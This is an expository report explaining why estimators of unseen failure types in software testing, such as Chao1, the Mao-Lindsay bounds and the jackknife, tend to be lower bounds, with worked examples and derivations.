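# Why estimates of the number of undiscovered failure types are only lower bounds

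## What test results record about failure types and what they leave out

Software testers run a system many times, record each distinct way it fails, and try to estimate how many other types of failure they have not yet seen. Ecologists face the same problem when they catalogue a forest's insects from a limited catch, because some species turn up in every trap, some only once and some never. They use the species caught only once or twice to estimate how many they missed, and testers have borrowed their formulas. When some types of failure are much harder to trigger than others, the estimate is usually too low, and testers cannot tell from their results how much too low.

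A failure type is one distinct way a system can fail, such as a crash at a particular line of code. Before any statistical analysis can begin, someone has to decide when two failures count as the same type.

### From animal species to software faults

The statistical methods for estimating unseen classes were first developed for codebreaking. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good needed the frequencies of rare elements in German ciphers, including elements that had not yet appeared in any intercepted message (Chao and Colwell, *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, 2017). Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), where he described it in terms of animal species and gave Turing much of the credit. The statistician Anne Chao derived formulas for the number of unseen classes in 1984 and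 1987, but few people outside statistics used them until Colwell and Coddington applied both to species counts in 1994.

Software testers approached the problem through capture–recapture, in which biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* describes how the method works in software inspections, where a defect counts as recaptured when a second inspector also finds it. When a fault is found in a running program, the programmer normally repairs it, so it never turns up a second time. Nayak (1988), in *Estimating Population-Size by Recapture Sampling*, therefore proposed "recapture debugging", in which the programmer repairs the fault but leaves a counter in its place that goes up each time the fault would have caused another failure. Lee and Gupta (1988), in *Estimating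 Residual Fault Hitting Rates by Recapture Sampling*, traced the idea to a 1977 paper by J. C. Huang and knew of no published data from such counters. Hayakawa and Yip (2000), in *A Gibbs-Sampler Approach to Estimate the Number of Faults in a System*, still had to simulate the repeat failures, because their record of 43 faults in an information system for registering aircraft movements held only the first failure from each.

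In *A note on estimating the number of errors in a system* (1988), Nayak assumed that every fault had the same failure rate and proved that, even then, no estimator based on the recapture data is right on average. Lee and Gupta cited experiments in which some faults caused failures more often than others. Hayakawa and Yip used the equal rate as a starting point but called it unrealistic, and warned that assuming equal rates and instant, perfect repair would probably make the estimate of remaining faults too low.

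Chao herself worked on software testing in *Reliability-estimation and stopping-rules for software testing, based on repeated appearances of bugs* (Yang and Chao, 1995). *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing as discovery of species", set out the full analogy. It mainly concerns fuzzers, tools that generate inputs automatically and feed them to a program. Each input corresponds to an animal or a trap, the program's input space to the forest, and whatever the tester observes (a bug, a crash, a path through the code) to a species. The analogy let testers use some thirty years of ecological estimators, most of which do not require equal rates.

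### The sampling model

A tester makes n independent test runs, with inputs and conditions drawn from the same distribution each time. Failure type i has a detection probability p_i, the chance that a single run triggers it. This probability is the same for every run but may differ by any amount between types. Statisticians call these differences heterogeneity. A run may trigger no failure types, one or several. The true number of failure types is called the richness, S.

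Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) call this the Bernoulli product model in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*. Each run triggers failure type i with probability p_i, independently of the other types and runs. Chao and Colwell use the same model for traps, recording only whether each species is present. The p_i add up to the average number of types that one run triggers, which need not be 1. In Good's original model, each draw yields one animal of exactly one species, so the probabilities must sum to 1. But the count for any single type over n runs or draws follows the same binomial distribution in both models, as *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) points out, which is why so many results carry over.

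A detection probability depends on both the fault and the way of testing. A bug that a fuzzer hits once in a million inputs may affect one customer in fifty. This point is central to *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026), where the same formula describes a machine's random inputs when the data come from a fuzzer, and people when the data are encounters reported by users. To connect the two, a tester can choose test cases with the same statistical properties as real use, which Littlewood and Wright, in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, call operational testing. A failure that the chosen way of testing can never trigger has p_i = 0, and S does not include it.

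The requirement that the p_i stay constant is easy to violate. Gotelli and Colwell, in *Estimating species richness*, compare sampling to taking jellybeans from a jar in which the proportions of the colours never change. An ordinary repair during the count violates the requirement because it sets one p_i to zero. So does a program that carries something over from one run to the next. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the example of a calculator that returns two different results when someone enters the same sum twice without clearing it. Böhme suggests restoring the program and its whole environment to the same state before each test.

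### Frequency counts

After n runs the tester can say of each observed type in how many runs it appeared. A type that fails twice within one run still counts once for that run. Sorting the types by these totals gives the frequency counts: f_1 is the number of types seen in exactly one run (singletons), f_2 the number seen in exactly two (doubletons), and so on. Adding them all gives the observed types, S_obs. The remaining count, f_0, is the number of types that no run triggered, and

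S = S_obs + f_0.

Everything on the right except f_0 is in the tester's notes.

If the p_i were known, the expected value of every count would follow from the binomial distribution. Type i appears in exactly k of n runs with probability C(n, k) p_i^k (1 − p_i)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and summing over all types gives the expected f_k. For small p_i a simpler formula comes very close. Write λ_i = n p_i for the detection rate, the expected number of appearances of type i in n runs. The Poisson approximation, which Good also used, puts the chance of exactly k appearances at e^(−λ_i) λ_i^k / k!, so that

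- E(f_0) ≈ Σ e^(−λ_i)
- E(f_1) ≈ Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i)
- E(f_2) ≈ Σ λ_i² e^(−λ_i) / 2

where E stands for the expected value and each sum runs over all S types, seen and unseen.

### A system with 100 failure types

Suppose a system has exactly 100 failure types and a tester makes 1,000 runs. Let p be the probability that a given type appears in a single run. Twenty types are common, with p = 0.01, so each should appear about ten times. Another twenty are occasional, with p = 0.001, and should appear about once each. The other sixty are rare, with p = 0.00001, so each has about a 1% chance of appearing at all in the 1,000 runs.

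An occasional type stays unseen with probability e^(−1), or about 0.368, so about 7.36 of the twenty stay unseen. A rare type stays unseen with probability e^(−0.01), or about 0.990, so about 59.40 of the sixty do. Testing almost always finds the common types. The same arithmetic gives the other expected counts.

| Group | Types | λ | Seen (S_obs) | Once (f_1) | Twice (f_2) | Unseen (f_0) | Summed p of unseen types |
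|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 10 | 20.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00001 |
| Occasional | 20 | 1 | 12.64 | 7.36 | 3.68 | 7.36 | 0.00736 |
| Rare | 60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 59.40 | 0.00059 |
| All | 100 | | 33.24 | 7.96 | 3.73 | 66.76 | 0.00796 |

The exact binomial sums match the bottom row to the decimals shown. A typical tester would therefore observe about 33 failure types, 8 of them singletons and 4 doubletons, while about 67 types would never have appeared.

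The tester has only a list of failures and how often each occurred, and does not know the values in the first three columns of the table. The list contains very little information about the rare group. On average, fewer than one of the eight or so singletons is a rare type, and in about 55% of such test campaigns (e^(−0.6)) none of the sixty rare types appears.

### How often the next run will show something new

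The last column of the table gives the sum of the detection probabilities of the types still unseen, which statisticians call the missing mass. It equals the expected number of new types in the next run. When it is small, it is also approximately the probability that the next run shows at least one new type. Here it is about 0.008, or one new type in roughly 126 runs.

The tester can estimate this figure without knowing any of the p_i by dividing the number of singletons by the number of runs, which gives f_1/n. A singleton is a failure type that occurred in one run and in none of the other 999. Each of the f_1 singletons therefore belongs to exactly one run, so on average a run produced f_1/n types that no other run did. Because the runs are independent and come from a fixed distribution, their order doesn't matter, and a further run should produce about as many new types.

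The expected value of f_1/n is Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), while the expected missing mass after n runs is Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n. The terms differ by a factor of 1 − p_i because the leave-one-out argument describes a tester with n − 1 runs. On average, f_1/n is therefore slightly too high as an estimate of the missing mass, but the difference hardly matters after a thousand runs. The derivation holds however the p_i vary, so heterogeneity, which makes S hard to estimate, does not affect this result.

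Böhme's *STADS* has a worked case. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer, spent a week on the image library libjpeg-turbo, and Böhme counted each distinct execution path, together with whether it crashed, as a species. After 12 hours AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths were singletons, so Böhme put the chance that the next input would reach a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the figures were 95 singletons in 124.8 million inputs, or about 8 in ten million, which meant some 15 minutes of fuzzing per new path. AFL's own display pointed the other way. At 12 hours it gave about 18 minutes since the last new path and at 24 hours only 31 seconds, although discoveries had become much rarer in between. (AFL bases new inputs on what earlier ones reached, so its runs are not strictly independent.)

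### Why 96% coverage can leave two thirds of the types unseen

Sample coverage is the share of the total detection probability that belongs to types already seen. It is unrelated to code coverage, which is the share of a program's elements that tests have executed. In the example, the p_i sum to 0.2206, with 0.2 from the common types, 0.02 from the occasional ones and 0.0006 from the rare ones. The unseen types account for 0.00796 of this total, so the sample coverage by Chao and Colwell's definition is 1 − 0.00796/0.2206, or about 96%.

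The tester can get nearly the same figure from the notes alone. The 1,000 runs should yield about 221 detections, counting repeats, and about 8 of these are singletons, so 1 − 8/221 is again about 96%. Good's version of the formula, 1 − f_1/n, would give 99.2% with n = 1,000 runs. It assumes that every draw belongs to some species, but four in five runs here trigger no failure, and those runs should not count as evidence that the tester has seen most of the failures.

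The tester has covered 96% of the detection probability but found only a third of the failure types. The figures differ because each type adds 1 to the richness, however rare it is, but adds only its detection probability, p_i, to the total used to calculate coverage. The detection probabilities of the sixty rarest types sum to 0.0006, out of a total of 0.2206 for all hundred. A tester who found only the other forty types would have a sample coverage of 99.7% and would still be missing 60% of the types.

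About 59 of the 67 unseen types are rare, but they hold only about 7% of the missing mass. Nearly all the rest belongs to the seven or so unseen occasional types, so the tester will mostly find those next. Another 1,000 runs should reveal about five new types, fewer than one of them rare, and would raise the coverage to 98.5% with more than 61 types still unseen. The tester would need about 69,000 runs to see half of the rare types.

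Which figure matters depends on the decision. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that someone about to release software should care about the chance that a user meets a new defect, and they fault most of the reliability literature for counting defects instead. Ten defects behind an obscure configuration menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. But someone who wants to know how many failure types are missing from a list needs f_0, the number of unseen types, which can't be calculated from the missing mass or the coverage alone. A missing mass of 0.008 could come from eight unseen types with p = 0.001 each, or from eight hundred with p = 0.00001 each. Good saw that f_0 would be large whenever f_1, the number of types seen exactly once, was large, and wrote that "we shall not for the most part attempt to estimate" f_0.

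## How Chao1 bounds the number of unseen types from below

Good left f_0 alone, but he did think it possible to find "an appropriate lower bound" to the number of species. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, quote him at the start of their own work on such bounds. The one most people use is Chao's formula of 1984. It needs only the singletons and the doubletons, and it puts the number of unseen types at

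f_1² / (2f_2).

A tester who has seen 33 failure types, 8 of them once and 4 of them twice, adds 64/8 = 8 and reports 41.

Ecologists call this estimator Chao1 when they count individual animals, and Chao2 when they count the traps or other sampling units in which each species appeared. A test run is a sampling unit, so testers technically use Chao2. The formulas differ only by a factor very close to 1, so this report calls both Chao1.

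### The derivation

The proof starts from the Poisson sums already given for the expected counts, with the last one doubled to clear the fraction:

- E(f_0) ≈ Σ e^(−λ_i)
- E(f_1) ≈ Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i)
- 2E(f_2) ≈ Σ λ_i² e^(−λ_i)

The sums differ only in whether they multiply e^(−λ_i) by 1, by λ_i or by λ_i². That pattern fits the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds for any two lists of numbers a_i and b_i:

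(Σ a_i b_i)² ≤ (Σ a_i²)(Σ b_i²).

Put a_i = e^(−λ_i/2) and b_i = λ_i e^(−λ_i/2). Then Σ a_i² is E(f_0), Σ b_i² is 2E(f_2), and Σ a_i b_i is E(f_1), so

[E(f_1)]² ≤ E(f_0) × 2E(f_2),

and dividing both sides by 2E(f_2) gives

E(f_0) ≥ [E(f_1)]² / (2E(f_2)).

The tester doesn't know the expected counts, so they use the observed f_1 and f_2 instead. The inequality holds for any rates λ_i, whether they are all equal or differ by a factor of a million. It also holds if the rates are random draws from an unknown distribution, which statisticians call the mixing distribution, because the sums then become integrals.

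The same steps work with the exact binomial probabilities instead of the Poisson approximation, using a_i = (1 − p_i)^(n/2) and b_i = p_i (1 − p_i)^(n/2 − 1). Chao and Colwell show that the only change is an extra factor of (n − 1)/n on the right-hand side. After 1,000 runs, this factor lowers the estimated number of unseen types by 0.1%.

A tester with no doubletons would have to divide by zero. The usual way out is a bias-corrected form,

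f_1(f_1 − 1) / (2(f_2 + 1)),

which becomes f_1(f_1 − 1)/2 when f_2 = 0. To see where it comes from, suppose that f_1 and f_2 were independent Poisson counts. The average of f_1(f_1 − 1) would then be exactly [E(f_1)]², and the average of 1/(f_2 + 1) would fall just short of 1/E(f_2) unless E(f_2) were small, so the corrected form would come out slightly below the bound on average. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, point out that its derivation assumes, among other things, equally detectable species, which often isn't true. Chao and Colwell keep the plain formula whenever f_2 is above zero and switch only when it is zero. In the system with 100 failure types that happens in about 1.6% of test campaigns, and the answer then jumps. Eight singletons and four doubletons give 8 unseen types, but eight singletons and no doubletons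 give 28.

### When the bound is exact

Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality only if b_i is the same multiple of a_i for every i. Since b_i/a_i = λ_i, the bound is exact only if all failure types have the same detection rate. Chao and Colwell say that this almost never happens in nature, but they also show that the bound is nearly exact if the types that testing could easily have missed have similar rates. The rates of common types can differ widely with little effect on the bound, because a common type has a factor e^(−λ_i) close to zero and so adds little to any of the three sums. Without its sixty rare types, the running example has twenty types with λ = 10 and twenty with λ = 1, and the expected counts give 7.29 unseen types against a true 7.36.

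Each doubleton appeared in two runs and would have been a singleton if either run were left out, so an average run raises about 2f_2/n types from one appearance to two. Spread over the f_1 singletons, this gives an average detection probability of about 2f_2/(n f_1). Dividing the missing mass, f_1/n, by this probability also gives the Chao1 estimate, f_1²/(2f_2). Chao1 is therefore the number of unseen types there would be if they were as easy to trigger, on average, as the types seen once. They are normally harder to trigger, so it takes more of them to make up the same missing mass. In the example, the missing mass is 0.00796 and the singletons have an average detection probability of 0.00094, which gives 8.5 unseen types. There are actually 66.8, with an average detection probability of 0.00012.

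Many ecologists still find Chao1 about right in practice. In *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species*, Béguinot (2014) tried to explain this by deriving the formula from a different premise, that the unseen share of species shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. He argued that common ecological distributions come close enough to this pattern. But with independent runs, the expected unseen share is an average of the S curves (1 − p_i)^n, and an average of exponentials is a single exponential only when all the p_i are equal, so the premise again amounts to assuming equal detection probabilities. Béguinot also reports a remark by Gotelli that Chao's estimates tend to rise as samples from the same community get larger, which they would not do if the smaller samples had given the right answer.

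### How far the bound falls short

The inequality has an exact version. Give each failure type a weight proportional to e^(−λ_i), its chance of being missed, and calculate the mean and variance of the detection rates with these weights. The weighted mean of λ is E(f_1)/E(f_0) and the weighted mean of λ² is 2E(f_2)/E(f_0). The squared coefficient of variation (CV², the variance divided by the square of the mean) is then

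CV² = 2E(f_0)E(f_2) / [E(f_1)]² − 1,

and rearranging gives

[E(f_1)]² / (2E(f_2)) = E(f_0) / (1 + CV²).

So when the counts equal their expected values, the Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen types is 1/(1 + CV²) times the true number. If the rates are equal, CV is zero and the estimate is exact. If the weighted standard deviation of the rates equals their mean, CV is one and the estimate is half the true number.

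In the running example, the weighted mean rate is 0.119 and CV² is 6.85. The formula gives 7.96²/(2 × 3.73), or about 8.5 unseen types, which is 13% of the true 66.8. Adding the 33.2 types a tester would expect to see gives an estimated total of 41.7, compared with a true total of 100. Most of the 8.5 comes from the occasional types, and the sixty rare types raise the estimate by only about 1.2.

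The tester can't use the exact version to correct the estimate, because CV² contains E(f_0), the number the tester is trying to estimate. Testing for longer may not reveal the problem. The next table shows the results of the same formulas for the same 100 types after more runs.

| Runs | Types seen | Types unseen | CV² | Share of unseen types found | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.2 | 66.8 | 6.9 | 13% | 41.7 |
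| 2,000 | 38.5 | 61.5 | 14.4 | 7% | 42.5 |
| 5,000 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 15.1 | 6% | 46.3 |
| 100,000 | 77.9 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 100% | 100.0 |

Between 1,000 and 2,000 runs the total barely changes and stays near forty, the number of common and occasional types, so a tester might wrongly conclude that it has reached the right value. After 100,000 runs those forty types have all appeared many times, every unseen type is rare with λ = 1, and the bound is exact.

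Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*, worked out how bad the shortfall can get if no type is rarer than some known limit. Their proof implies that if all S types have a detection rate of at least λ_min, the shortfall on expected counts is at most

S e^(−λ_min) / (1 + λ_min/0.557)².

If even the rarest type is expected to appear once, the worst-case shortfall is less than 5% of S. If the rarest type has λ = 0.01, as in the example, the worst-case shortfall is 96% of S, well above the example's shortfall of 58 types out of 100. In the worst case, about 99 of every 100 types have the lowest permitted rate, and the remaining one is expected to appear about 2.6 times. A type with that rate quite often appears exactly twice, and because there are so few other doubletons, this is enough to inflate f_2 and lower the estimate.

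### One set of test results

The bound holds for expected counts, but a tester has only one set of actual counts, and these vary. The estimate from a single campaign can therefore exceed the true number of types. Suppose again that the system has only the forty common and occasional types. A tester who observes 33 types, including 9 singletons and 2 doubletons, which is not an unusual result, will add 81/4 ≈ 20 and report 53.

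Even the average estimate over many campaigns can be too high when the rates are nearly equal. One reason is that the average of f_1² is larger than the square of the average f_1. Rajaraman and colleagues show that this effect alone can raise the estimate at most 1/λ_min above the true number of unseen types. Dividing by a small and variable f_2 can raise the average further. In the full example, with its hundred types, heterogeneity in the rates lowers the estimate so much that chance seldom brings it up to the true number.

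Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, supplied a confidence interval. If r = f_1/f_2, the variance of the estimate is roughly

f_2 (r⁴/4 + r³ + r²/2).

For the tester with 8 singletons and 4 doubletons, the variance is 56, so the estimate of 8 unseen types has a standard deviation of about 7.5. Because such estimates have a long tail to the right, the method treats the logarithm of the estimated number of unseen types as normally distributed. This also keeps the lower end of the interval from falling below the number of types already seen. The 95% interval is 35 to 71 failure types, which is entirely below the true number of 100.

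The arithmetic is correct, but the interval only describes how much f_1²/(2f_2) would vary between campaigns, around the value the formula gives on expected counts, here 41.7. In a system ten times as large, with 330 types seen, 80 singletons and 40 doubletons, the estimate is 410 and the interval runs from 375 to 471, while the true number is 1,000. The larger sample makes the interval narrower relative to the estimate, but the estimate is proportionally just as far off. A different interval would not solve this, since Mao and Lindsay prove that an interval allowing for every possible mixture of rates must often have no finite upper limit.

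### Bounds that use more of the counts

Chao1 estimates the number of unseen types without using the types seen three or more times. Those types carry some information about how much the rates differ, and several statisticians have tried to use it.

Replacing Chao1's combination of f_1 and f_2 with one that uses other counts doesn't improve the bound. Puig and Kokonendji, whose 2017 result Chao and Colwell review, derived a family of lower bounds of the same kind. One of them is f_1f_2/(3f_3), which gives 7.2 unseen types in the running example, where Chao1 gives 8.5. They proved that, under a Poisson mixture, no bound in the family is tighter than Chao1. An improved bound has to add the higher counts to Chao1's combination.

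Chiu and colleagues did so in 2014 with an estimator called iChao1 (the i stands for "improved"). They used the Good–Turing method to estimate part of Chao1's bias from the types seen three and four times. For a large number of runs, iChao1 adds to Chao1 the quantity

(f_3 / 4f_4) × (f_1 − f_2f_3 / 2f_4),

or nothing if the bracket is negative. The expected counts in the example are f_3 = 1.38 and f_4 = 0.68, so the addition is 2.1 and the total rises from 41.7 to 43.9. A real tester would often be unable to calculate it, because about half of all campaigns would have no type seen exactly four times, and the formula divides by f_4.

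Chao and Colwell call iChao1 a lower bound with reduced bias, but its guarantee is weaker than Chao1's. Suppose a system has 25 failure types, 22 that each occur λ = 0.9 times on average and three with λ = 6. If both formulas use expected counts, which removes sampling error, Chao1 gives 24.8 types and iChao1 gives 27, two more than exist. iChao1 can overestimate in this way because its correction to Chao1 relies on approximations that do not always hold.

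Mao and Lindsay found a sequence of bounds that does keep the guarantee. Each bound can be understood as the smallest number of unseen types consistent with the expected counts. About 22 types, all with λ = 0.94, would produce the same expected singletons and doubletons as the hundred types in the example, and would leave 8.5 types unseen. We cannot rule out that system from E(f_1) and E(f_2) alone, so we cannot prove a bound higher than 8.5 from them. Chao1 is the best possible bound from two counts, and it corresponds to a system in which every type has the same detection rate.

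With four counts one can fit two rates. Write m_k = k! E(f_k), so that m_1 is E(f_1), m_2 is 2E(f_2), m_3 is 6E(f_3) and m_4 is 24E(f_4). The smallest number of unseen types that agrees with all four is

(m_1²m_4 − 2m_1m_2m_3 + m_2³) / (m_2m_4 − m_3²).

For any k, Mao and Lindsay put m_1 to m_k in a vector a, put m_(i+j) in row i and column j of a matrix Γ, and calculate a′Γ⁻¹a. Dividing this by the expected number of observed types gives θ_k, the estimated odds that a type has gone unseen. The estimated total is S_obs(1 + θ_k), which is Chao1 when k = 1. Each increase of k by one uses two more counts and allows one more detection rate. The bounds rise until k equals the true number of different rates, where the bound is exact. If the rates vary continuously, the bounds approach the true value without reaching it.

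The running example has three rates. On expected counts, the one-rate bound is 8.50 unseen types, the two-rate bound is 8.76, and the three-rate bound is 66.76, which is the full number. The two-rate bound is only slightly higher than the one-rate bound because the best-fitting rates are 0.90 and 5.86. The additional rate accounts for common types that turned up only three or four times, so the rare types still have no rate of their own. The two-rate result also means that no guaranteed bound based on the first four counts can exceed 8.76, whereas iChao1 estimates 10.6 unseen types.

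### Why variance grows as bias falls

The three-rate bound recovers all 66.76 unseen types from six counts only because the calculation uses exact expected counts. The sixty rare types contribute 0.594 to the expected number of singletons and 0.003 to the expected number of doubletons. Calculating the bound requires estimating how rare these types are from the ratio of the two contributions, after separating them from the 7.36 singletons and 3.68 doubletons contributed by the occasional types, so even a tiny error in f_2 can be much larger than the rare types' 0.003.

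If E(f_2) is too high by 0.001 and everything else is exact, the estimated total falls from 100 to about 84. If E(f_2) is too low by 0.001, the total rises to about 132. A real f_2 is a whole number that typically varies by one or two from campaign to campaign, so the three-rate bound is useless to this tester. Chao1 is far less sensitive because it doesn't try to separate the rare types from the others. Any attempt to reduce the bias makes the estimate more sensitive to small errors, because the information that distinguishes a very rare type from a moderately rare one lies in small differences between counts, and a method that magnifies those differences also magnifies the chance errors in them.

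With more data the higher bounds become more useful. Mao and Lindsay applied theirs to 2,586 expressed sequence tags, short pieces of genetic sequence that each identify an active gene. The tags came from 1,825 different genes, of which 1,434 appeared once, 253 twice, 71 three times and 33 four times. They calculated the bounds in two ways, from the raw counts and from a mixing distribution fitted to the counts, and then simulated 400 new samples from the fitted distribution to see how much the estimates varied. Expressed as total numbers of genes, their results are approximately these:

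| Detection rates allowed | Total from raw counts | Total from fitted distribution | Lowest 5% of simulated estimates fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Chao1) | 5,890 | 5,890 | 5,410 |
| 2 | 7,020 | 7,390 | 6,260 |
| 3 | 7,300 | 7,430 | 6,290 |
| 4 | 7,430 | 7,430 | 6,310 |
| 5 | 8,040 | 7,430 | 6,310 |

Mao and Lindsay chose the two-rate bound from the fitted distribution, 7,392 genes, which is about 1,500 more than Chao1. The two-rate bound has a wider spread, with about 1,130 genes between the estimate and the lower 5% point, compared with about 480 for Chao1. Even so, its lower 5% point is well above Chao1's estimate, which is good evidence that the genes differ in how often they appear and that Chao1 is too low here. The five-rate total from the raw counts, in the last row, is less trustworthy because it depends on f_10, and only two genes appeared exactly ten times.

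A smaller data set comes from a cholera outbreak in an Indian village, where 32 households had one case, 16 had two, six had three and one had four. A single rate fitted these 55 households, so every bound in the sequence from the fitted distribution was the same, about 88 affected households. This doesn't prove that all the households had the same rate, because a group with a very low rate would have added almost nothing to any of the four counts.

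Daley and Smith (2016), in *Better lower bounds for missing species*, extended the approach to DNA sequencing, where a sample can contain millions of molecules. They built on a framework that Bernard Harris published in 1959. Chao's bound, published 25 years later, is a special case of it. Harris gave each type a weight of λe^(−λ) in place of e^(−λ). These weights add up to E(f_1), the weighted sum of the rates is 2E(f_2), the weighted sum of their squares is 6E(f_3), and so on. The number of unseen types is the weighted sum of 1/λ, and the lower bound is the smallest value of this sum that is consistent with the known ones. Gaussian quadrature, a standard numerical technique for such problems, finds it by replacing the unknown distribution with a few well-chosen points. With k points it matches the first 2k counts and gives the same bound as Mao and Lindsay's θ_k, but it is fast enough for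 very large samples.

The method also checks whether the observed counts could have come from any mixture of k rates, and if they couldn't, it tries a smaller k. This matters a good deal for a tester with few failures. If the tester has seen 8 types once, 4 twice, 1 three times and 1 four times, the counts fail the check for two rates, so the method uses Chao1 instead and gives 8 unseen types. If one more type had appeared three times, the counts would have passed and the two-rate bound would have been 10.7. A much larger example from Daley and Smith is a blood sample with 705,621 distinct immune-cell receptors, of which 603,776 appeared once and 3,691 appeared four times. Chao1 estimates a total of 3.2 million receptors, and the two-rate formula estimates 4.2 million.

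Large samples don't remove the instability. Daley and Smith simulated populations of one million types with two or three different rates. In one population, 10% of the types had λ = 1 and 90% had λ = 0.1. Chao1's formula gives about 460,000 types for this population, while the median of Daley and Smith's own estimates was very close to the true million. But a few of their estimates were far too high. With three rates, the largest reached hundreds of millions, and Chao1, though always too low, had by far the smallest root mean square error of the four methods they compared.

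To remedy this, Daley and Smith resample the observed counts many times, calculate the estimate for each resample and take the median, which limits the influence of extreme values. In further simulations, of a million immune-cell receptors whose frequencies followed a power law, their method came closer to the true number on average than any other method they tried, and had the lowest root mean square error. In two of the three populations, though, some of its estimates exceeded the true number. They considered the greater accuracy worth this drawback, and noted that Chao1's estimates had stayed below the true number throughout.

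## How the jackknife and coverage-based estimators correct the count

Chao's formula is a lower bound by design, but the jackknife and coverage-based estimators are meant to estimate the true number of failure types. The jackknife measures how many types a tester would lose by leaving out some of the runs, and extrapolates from that loss to the types not yet seen. Coverage-based methods estimate the observed types' share of the total detection probability and scale up the count to match. In the running example, both give about 40 of the 100 types, close to the Chao1 estimate.

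### Leaving out runs

The jackknife is a general statistical technique for reducing bias. Burnham and Overton, in *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary* (1978), adapted it to animals that differ in how easily a trap catches them. They assumed that the expected number of observed types approaches the true number along a series in 1/n,

E(S_obs) = S + a_1/n + a_2/n² + …,

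where a_1, a_2 and so on are unknown constants that do not depend on the number of runs, n.

Suppose that only the a_1 term matters. The expected count is then S + a_1/n after n runs and S + a_1/(n − 1) after n − 1 runs. Multiplying the first by n and the second by n − 1 and subtracting makes a_1 cancel and leaves S. The tester already has a count for n runs, and can get one for n − 1 by leaving out each run in turn and averaging the results. An average run contains f_1/n types that appear in no other run, so the average count with one run left out is S_obs − f_1/n, and the first-order jackknife is

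n S_obs − (n − 1)(S_obs − f_1/n) = S_obs + f_1(n − 1)/n.

The second-order jackknife also gets rid of a_2, for which the tester needs the average count with two runs left out. A singleton disappears if its run is one of the two, which has a chance of 2/n. A doubleton disappears only if both of its runs are left out, which has a chance of 2/(n(n − 1)). If S_n, S_(n−1) and S_(n−2) stand for the average counts with no run, one run and two runs left out, the combination that cancels both constants is

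½[n² S_n − 2(n − 1)² S_(n−1) + (n − 2)² S_(n−2)].

Putting in the counts gives the formula that Gotelli and Colwell list for incidence data,

S_obs + f_1(2n − 3)/n − f_2(n − 2)²/(n(n − 1)).

After a thousand runs the fractions hardly matter, and the two estimators are approximately S_obs + f_1 and S_obs + 2f_1 − f_2. A tester who has seen 33 failure types, 8 of them once and 4 of them twice, gets estimates of 41 and 45. The expected counts for the system with 100 types give estimates of 41.2 and 45.4.

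Chao1 also gave 41 for this tester, by coincidence. It adds f_1 multiplied by f_1/(2f_2), so it agrees with the first-order jackknife when there are twice as many singletons as doubletons. Chao1 gives a higher estimate than the jackknife when the ratio of singletons to doubletons is above two, and a lower one when it is below two.

### Where the series breaks down

The true shortfall of S_obs is Σ(1 − p_i)^n, the sum of each type's chance of going unseen. For some populations this sum behaves like a series in 1/n. If the detection probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of going unseen is 1/(n + 1), which equals 1/n − 1/n² + 1/n³ − … A biologist who trapped such a population for ten nights would miss 9.1% of the animals on average, and the first-order jackknife would fall short by 0.9%.

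Doubling the number of runs would halve a shortfall of a_1/n, but it barely changes the contribution of a failure type with p far below 1/n. A type with p = 0.00001, for example, has a 99.0% chance of going unseen in 1,000 runs and a 98.0% chance in 2,000. It adds almost a full unit to the shortfall at either length, and continues to do so until the number of runs approaches 100,000. An a_1/n term cannot represent this nearly constant contribution. Because the jackknife works only from the change in the count as runs are added, it cannot distinguish a constant shortfall from no shortfall.

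The formulas make it possible to calculate what a single type adds to each estimate on average. A type with detection rate λ has a chance 1 − e^(−λ) of adding 1 to S_obs and a chance λe^(−λ) of being a singleton, so it adds

1 − e^(−λ)(1 − λ)

to the first-order jackknife and, by the same reasoning,

1 − e^(−λ)(1 − 2λ + λ²/2)

to the second-order one. A perfect estimator would give 1 for every λ.

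| Detection rate λ | Added to S_obs | Added to first-order jackknife | Added to second-order jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.186 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 1.184 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 1.135 | 1.135 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.027 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The first-order jackknife doubles the expected number of very rare types observed, and the second-order jackknife triples it, but that number is negligible to begin with. In the example, the sixty rare types add only 1.2 to the first-order estimate and 1.8 to the second-order estimate.

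The second-order estimate of 45.4 is closer to the true number, 100, than the first-order estimate of 41.2, but mainly because it overcounts the occasional types. These twenty types, with λ = 1, add 20.0 to the first-order estimate, which is correct, but 23.7 to the second-order estimate. A system with only the forty common and occasional types would have a second-order estimate of 43.7. Very little of the increase from 41.2 to 45.4 comes from the types that are actually missing.

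### Ceilings and higher orders

The first-order jackknife can't exceed twice the number of types seen, because f_1 can't be larger than S_obs. The second-order jackknife can't exceed three times that number, and reaches this limit only if every observed type is a singleton. A tester who has seen 33 types therefore can't get a second-order estimate above 99. Chao1 isn't limited to a fixed multiple of the number of types seen, because f_1 can be any multiple of f_2.

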